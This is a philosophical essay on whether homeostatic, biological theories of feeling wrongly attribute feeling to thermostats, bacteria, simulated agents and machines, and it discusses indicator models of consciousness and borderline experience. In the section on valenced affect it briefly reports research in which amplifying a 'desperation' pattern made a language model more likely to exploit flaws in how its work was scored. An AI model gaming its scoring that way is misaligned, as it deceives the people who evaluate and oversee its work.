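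He also cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who looks for the origin of feeling in the voltage that living cells maintain across their membranes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* puts it at about 150 millivolts across five nanometres. When food or oxygen runs short, the voltage changes, which alters the shape of thousands of proteins at once. A bacterium would then have a single physical signal of its overall condition. The idea is attractive because a system can be precarious without registering its own condition. But a car's voltage also drops when its battery is nearly flat, dimming the lights and slowing the fan together, and nobody takes this as evidence that the car feels anything.

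Seth says little about what distinguishes conscious organisms from others, except that some of the others may not need to combine many kinds of bodily and external signals to survive. His view therefore excludes the thermostat, but it needs another condition to determine whether bacteria and plants are conscious.

Commentators on the article have questioned whether consciousness should be restricted to living systems. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner calls the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could support consciousness.

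In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of the biological view but thinks Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake. If Godfrey-Smith is right, Seth loses his main link between metabolism and experience, the claim that both work by minimizing free energy. He would then need another reason why self-maintenance matters to feeling.

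Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists do not always make clear which property computers lack, or why it matters. Precariousness is a fairly clear answer to the first question, since a computer does not have to keep running to stay intact.

### Fuchs on being alive and Bennett on death

The philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs connects feeling more closely to life. In *The Feeling of Being Alive*, Fuchs (2012) divides this feeling into vitality, a person's basic mood, and conation, which covers drives, needs and affects. He argues that self-awareness is a manifestation of the life of the whole organism, not a model of the self that some part of the organism produces. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that he develops the idea in a 2026 article, where he locates the sufficient basis of self-awareness in the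 self-regulation that sustains the organism.

Fuchs describes some feelings well. A person with flu feels ill all over, and this does not seem like reading a report on the state of the body. But the claim about sufficiency is hard to reconcile with general anaesthesia, under which the body keeps sustaining itself, mostly without help, while the patient feels nothing. Fuchs could say that the drug disrupts the whole organism by disrupting the brain, but he would then have to explain why this disruption abolishes feeling when the loss of a kidney does not.

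Natural selection has a larger role in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, in which Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) give a mathematical account of how organisms come to interpret their surroundings. An organism's sensory input is unlabelled, so the organism has to sort it into what is good and what is bad for it. Selection favours organisms that act to stay alive and reproduce. Bennett and his colleagues, who sum up their view as "death grounds meaning", hold that felt quality arises in such organisms because it links causes to affects and so motivates them to act.

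The possibility of death and a history of selection are different, and it is unclear how much each contributes to feeling. A mule will die but normally cannot reproduce, and few people doubt that it feels pain. If a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a dog from chemicals, the copy would have no ancestors for selection to act on, but most people would expect it to feel pain when injured. Bennett and his colleagues could say that the copy has the kind of organization that selection produces. In that case the organization matters to feeling, and selection explains only how that organization usually arises.

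Engineers also use selection. A program can design an aerial by generating thousands of candidates, deleting the worst and varying the rest, and nobody thinks the surviving designs feel anything. Bennett and his colleagues can reply that the designs do not act to preserve themselves. But bacteria do act to preserve themselves, and natural selection has shaped them for billions of years. Bennett and his colleagues also expect felt experience without more sophisticated forms of consciousness to be common, so they may accept more of the objection's cases than most people would.

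Their account also has to explain what feeling adds, a challenge Harnad raised, because selection would equally favour an unfelt signal with the same effects on behaviour.

### Can a simulated agent die?

Solms and colleagues say that their agent, unlike a language model, has existential stakes. When it is wrong about how to meet its needs, it moves towards "its own oblivion", whereas a language model's mistakes have no consequence for its survival. They put "survival" in quotation marks and say the agent is in many ways not so different from one that learns to play a computer game.

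In the version on 36 squares, the agent dies when a number that stands for food or water reaches zero and the program ends the trial. The computer is unharmed, and the researchers can run the program again. If they deleted the rule that ends the trial, the agent could go on moving around the grid without food. No one can keep a starving bacterium alive this way, because its reactions stop when they run out of material.

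The researchers could have the computer erase the agent's program whenever food reached zero. The agent would then have something to lose, but the rule would only make the program easier to destroy. It would not make it precarious, because a file stays on a disk without doing anything. An outside threat can create real stakes, as it does for a hostage, but a hostage's life needs constant upkeep even without the threat.

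Seth makes the more general point that nothing gets wet in a computer that forecasts the weather. Some people reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth correctly answers that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the question at issue. But his own example cannot settle the question either, because some simulations do produce the real thing. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies. Seth agrees that a simulation of a computation is the real thing.

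The dispute depends on whether Solms's agent really survives or only simulates surviving. If to survive is to keep one's material parts from falling apart, the agent only simulates it, as a computer simulates rain. But the agent really does estimate a need and choose what to do about it, much as a computer really adds numbers. Solms can therefore still claim that his agent feels, but only if feeling depends on the estimating and choosing. He cannot also claim that the agent meets the condition of precariousness.

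### What Seth grants about robots

Solms and colleagues cite Seth in support of their agent. They accurately quote him on robots with real but non-biological homeostasis, including his qualification "but not autopoiesis". They also claim that he accepts such robots as alive and conscious, but this does not follow from what he wrote.

Seth mentions the robots as an example of how having a body might help make the right kind of organization possible. He concludes that artificial consciousness would require machines that are alive in some relevant sense, but he also says there can be life without consciousness. To get from homeostasis to consciousness, Solms and colleagues would have to show that the robots were alive without autopoiesis, and that being alive was enough to make them conscious.

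They also write that, for Seth, affective consciousness is "grounded in" active inference, cybernetics, autopoiesis and the free energy principle, which they describe as independent of any particular material. In his article, Seth uses "grounded in" to describe his case for biological naturalism. He thinks prediction in living brains plausibly depends on the material they are made of.

Solms and colleagues add that engineers can create autopoiesis too and cite a 2013 paper by Karl Friston as experimental proof. But Friston simulated a primordial soup on a computer, so his result raises the same question about simulation as their agent does.

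### Which machines are precarious?

Precariousness excludes machines as they are now built. Language models, vacuum cleaners and electric cars all remain intact when they stop running, and so does the computer that runs Solms's agent. The boiler with the adjustable pilot flame is an exception if processes that sustain one another are enough to qualify. A theorist who does not want to attribute feelings to the boiler should therefore require more than such processes.

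If the further requirement is only that a machine hold its body together and replace its damaged parts, Schwitzgebel's robot would meet it. He sees no obstacle in principle to building the robot with ordinary engineering tools. On that reading, if somebody built one, the theorist would have to accept that it feels.

If the machine must also *produce* its parts, it is unclear whether the robot meets the condition, because nobody has said how much production is enough. Joining three pieces of a leg is probably too little. A machine that made its own processors and motors from raw materials, and used them to make more, would be a much stronger candidate. Seth allows that such a machine could count as alive without being made of carbon.

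Seth discusses *xenobots*, small clusters of frog cells that organize themselves and behave in ways the same cells would not in a frog. Each cell makes its own membrane and would break down if it stopped working. If xenobots count as machines, then the condition already admits some machines, but for the same reason that it admits bacteria.

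## Combining the conditions and allowing degrees of feeling

Each of the four restrictions handles some of the awkward cases but not others. Precariousness excludes today's machines but not bacteria, while neural mapping excludes bacteria but does not explain why people rarely feel their own blood pressure. A homeostatic theorist might do better to combine several conditions, either requiring all of them or treating each as evidence of feeling. The theorist could also treat feeling as a matter of degree and say that a bacterium feels very slightly.

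### Requiring all the conditions

Suppose a system feels only if it has a neural map of its body, ranks several needs, uses a model to compare future actions, and would fall apart without its own activity.

| System | Neural map | Ranks needs | Compares actions | Precarious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | no | no | no | no |
| *E. coli* | no | doubtful | doubtful | yes |
| Plant | no | doubtful | probably not | yes |
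| Immune system | no | no | probably not | disputed |
| Server-room controller | no | yes | yes | no |
| Newborn baby | yes | probably | doubtful | yes |
| Dog | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If all four conditions are required, dogs qualify and everything on the objection's original list is excluded, as most people would wish. But the neural map condition alone would give this result. The other three might only exclude the baby as well, which nobody wants. Adding a condition can never readmit a system that another condition wrongly excludes, so a theorist who requires all four must accept every wrongful exclusion that any of them makes.

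If the theorist relaxes the first condition so that a machine's record of its own state counts as a map, the other conditions matter more. The theorist then has to rely on the precariousness condition to exclude the controller. The methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors may also count as a map, so excluding the bacterium would depend on whether it ranks and compares, which is uncertain.

Having several candidate conditions makes it safer to conclude that a thermostat doesn't feel. The thermostat fails all four, so we can exclude it if feeling requires any one of them, even if we don't know which. If each condition independently had an even chance of being necessary, the chance that at least one was necessary would be 15 in 16. For a system that fails only one condition, the chance that the failed condition was necessary would be 1 in 2.

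A theorist who requires all four conditions also has to explain why they belong together. The theorist can describe what each contributes to keeping an animal alive. Precariousness makes a shortage bad for the animal, the map registers the shortage, ranking puts it ahead of other needs, and prediction lets the animal act in time. This is a sensible account of survival, but as far as anyone has shown, each step could happen without feeling. The theorist still has to explain why all four could not happen together without it.

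Khadangi gives a more unified reason for combining conditions. He requires a continuing process that must bear its own consequences, in order to identify which thing would be the subject of an experience. He applied these requirements to language models with publicly available weights. A copied state behaved exactly like the original when he matched the random choices, and a rebuilt process kept the same computational state although the original had ended. So two systems can behave alike and still differ on his conditions, but these experiments do not test his conjecture that a process meeting them has experiences.

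### Treating the conditions as evidence

A theorist who doubts that any single condition is necessary can weigh them instead. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Shamil Chandaria of Google DeepMind wrote with thirteen others, sets out a way to do this. It describes a system at five levels and lists 37 indicators of consciousness:

- behaviour (9 indicators)
- computation (7)
- the way the system's physical parts affect one another (7)
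- the system's organization as an organism (6)
- its interaction with its environment (8)

The six organismic indicators are precariousness, homeostatic or allostatic regulation, interoceptive inference, valenced affect, embodied agency and physical state-sensing. A system has physical state-sensing if its parts physically change with its overall condition and the change affects what it does next.

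An indicator counts as evidence if it is more common in conscious systems than in others. If 90 per cent of conscious systems and 30 per cent of others had it, finding it would triple the odds of consciousness, raising a probability of 20 per cent to 43 per cent. The model calculates a probability for each of the five levels and then averages them, with users giving more weight to the levels they think consciousness is more likely to depend on. The result is the probability of consciousness of any kind, not of affect in particular.

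Chandaria and colleagues made up the inputs for the following examples to illustrate how the model works, so the results are not estimates of whether anything is conscious.

| System | Equal weights | 80% on behaviour and computation | 80% on organism and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist's reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
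| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The fly has all six organismic indicators. The optimist credits the language model with most of the behavioural and computational ones, while the sceptic credits it only with passing conversational tests. The thermostat scores zero even though Chandaria and colleagues charitably grant it two indicators: homeostatic regulation and responses scaled to the situation.

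On this model, regulation alone is far from sufficient for consciousness. But its weight as evidence depends on how often it occurs in things that are not conscious, which is what the overgeneration objection is about. Someone who thinks bacteria feel nothing will find regulation in countless unfeeling things and give it little weight, while a biopsychist, who counts bacteria as conscious, will give it more. Chandaria and colleagues adapted their figures from an earlier model's ratings and acknowledge that figures suited to humans may not suit very different systems.

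The model also assumes that the indicators at each level are independent, given whether the system has the kind of organization that would make it conscious at that level. This is doubtful for living things, in which several of the organismic indicators regularly occur together. Suppose each of the six organismic indicators is three times as common in conscious systems as in others. If they are independent, finding all six multiplies the odds by 729, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to about 99 per cent. If they always occur together, finding all six is no stronger evidence than finding one, and raises the probability only to 25 per cent.

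### The indicators applied to a bacterium

Chandaria and colleagues do not include a bacterium among their examples, but we can go through the six organismic indicators for *E. coli*.

| Indicator | Does *E. coli* meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precariousness | yes | It makes its own parts and breaks down if its metabolism stops for good. |
| Regulation | yes | It keeps its internal acidity nearly steady when the acidity outside changes, and its metabolism influences its swimming. |
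| Interoceptive inference | doubtful | It senses some of its internal conditions, but it is unclear that it predicts or infers them. |
| Valenced affect | disputed | It approaches some things and avoids others, but people disagree about whether it feels anything. |
| Embodied agency | yes, if we ignore feeling | Its internal state alters its movements in ways that tend to keep it alive. |
| Physical state-sensing | yes | The voltage across its membrane changes when energy runs short, and this voltage helps to drive its flagella. |

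So *E. coli* clearly has three of the six indicators. It has a fourth if we ignore the requirement that an agent's actions be motivated by its "felt relationship to its own condition". None of the six explicitly requires a nervous system, which was the only condition in the conjunction that clearly excluded bacteria.

The bacterium would score lower at other levels. There is no good evidence, for example, that it models itself or monitors its own thinking. Conversational tests do not apply to it, and Chandaria and colleagues say that an inapplicable test should count neither for nor against a system. The overall result would depend heavily on the weight given to each level. But a homeostatic theorist, who would presumably put most of the weight on the organism, cannot expect the model to give a bacterium and a thermostat similar results.

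Valenced affect is a poor indicator because its definition includes what is in dispute. The paper defines it partly as "a felt quality of better or worse". Anyone who could establish that a bacterium had this would already know, without the model, that the bacterium was conscious. The fly receives credit for valenced affect because it approaches and avoids things, but a bacterium does that too. Giving both credit for their behaviour ignores the gap that Thompson identified between responding to what is good or bad and feeling it, while applying the definition requires us to know that either of them feels before giving it credit.

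McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, proposes getting round this by asking whether a system has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. We can conclude that they do not, without deciding whether they are conscious, because they lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart.

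This change removes the circularity but leaves the indicator as weak evidence of consciousness. Learning that a bacterium's response to acid would be unpleasant if the bacterium were conscious does not tell us whether it is conscious. McClelland accepts this and uses the test mainly to rule out sentience when a system has no such states. These states are also harder to identify than cone cells. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses research by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found an internal pattern representing desperation in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the pattern made the model more likely to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. The paper treats this as a partial match for valenced affect, present at the computational level but not at the organismic level, because the model has nothing at stake. Two theorists could therefore agree about what the pattern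 does but disagree about whether it would be unpleasant even in a conscious system.

### Faint feeling and borderline feeling

The fly's score of 0.913 measures confidence that flies feel, not how much they feel, so someone could be almost certain that flies feel and also think they feel very little. But if feeling itself comes in degrees, a homeostatic theory might imply only that bacteria feel very faintly, which sounds less absurd.

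Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He sets aside the first two options because they conflict with mainstream scientific views. He rejects the sharp line because the properties consciousness might depend on, such as how widely a brain shares information, come in degrees. He concludes that some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, just as some men are borderline cases of baldness.

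A borderline feeling is different from a faint one, which is definitely a feeling, just as a penny is definitely money. Schwitzgebel doubts that we could find an animal with only a "penny" of consciousness. A lizard sees in detail, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than one grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and continues down to the simplest possible sensing system, such as Chalmers's thermostat.

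Ulterior appeals to faint feeling are therefore a poor answer to the objection. If a theory implies that a thermostat feels anything at all, anyone who believes that it feels nothing still has a counterexample. Faint feelings might also matter morally. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers giving less sentient beings a lower moral standing, and notes that someone would first have to specify how sentience and moral standing are related. It also says that a being with less feeling than ours could still be capable of "real suffering and real joy". A human body contains tens of trillions of bacteria, so if each could suffer even slightly, a course of antibiotics might matter a great deal.

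Allowing borderline cases of feeling helps the homeostatic theorist more. If bacteria neither definitely feel nor definitely lack feeling, they are not a clear counterexample to a theory that treats them as borderline. Critics then have to rely on the thermostat, which was already their strongest case.

Many philosophers think borderline experience is impossible. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen compare having a subjective point of view with belonging to the United Nations, which a country either does or does not. It seems impossible to imagine a state that is only *sort of* like something. Schwitzgebel replies that imagination is the wrong test, because any state we can imagine from the inside will definitely be like something, and so not borderline. This explains why we would fail to imagine borderline states even if they existed, but the case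 that they do exist has to come from his argument against a sharp line.

In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) describes how experience could have developed gradually in animals without being present in every cell. All known cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that matter to their survival, which gives them what he calls a thin point of view. Nervous systems may first have served to coordinate the movements of a whole body. The small freshwater animal *Hydra* still has several separate nerve nets with different jobs. Later animals linked sensing and action more closely. Even a nematode worm with about 300 neurons uses some of them to account for how its own movements affect its senses. In many animals, large-scale patterns of brain activity also came to respond to several senses at once and guide behaviour. Godfrey-Smith thinks experience arises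 when enough of these features occur together.

On this view, a bacterium can have some of the ingredients of experience without having a small amount of experience. Godfrey-Smith points out that more people do not count as tall just because height comes in degrees. He also rejects a single scale of sentience, because organisms can differ in many relevant ways. But he sets pleasure and pain aside, so a homeostatic theorist would still have to explain how affect in particular arose.

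This is a better answer to the objection than faint feeling, but it depends on the list of ingredients. Several of the important ones are features of nervous systems, and we still need a reason to think they matter to experience. Godfrey-Smith finds it hard not to see an animal with all the ingredients as something like an experiencing being, but adds that such intuitions do not count for much on their own. A theorist who accepts degrees of feeling therefore still needs a restriction on which systems feel.

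Machines could be borderline cases too. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system that makes information available to some of its processes but not others. If consciousness depends on sharing information widely, such a system might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. This differs from the verdict *undecided*, because even a theory with clear requirements could imply that a machine is borderline.

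Accepting borderline cases solves one problem for the restrictions. Precariousness and the use of models both come in degrees, and nobody could say how much of either was enough for feeling. A gradualist can reply that there need not be an exact threshold, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. But this does not always make bacteria borderline cases. If what matters is how much of itself a system produces, for example, bacteria still rank above humans.
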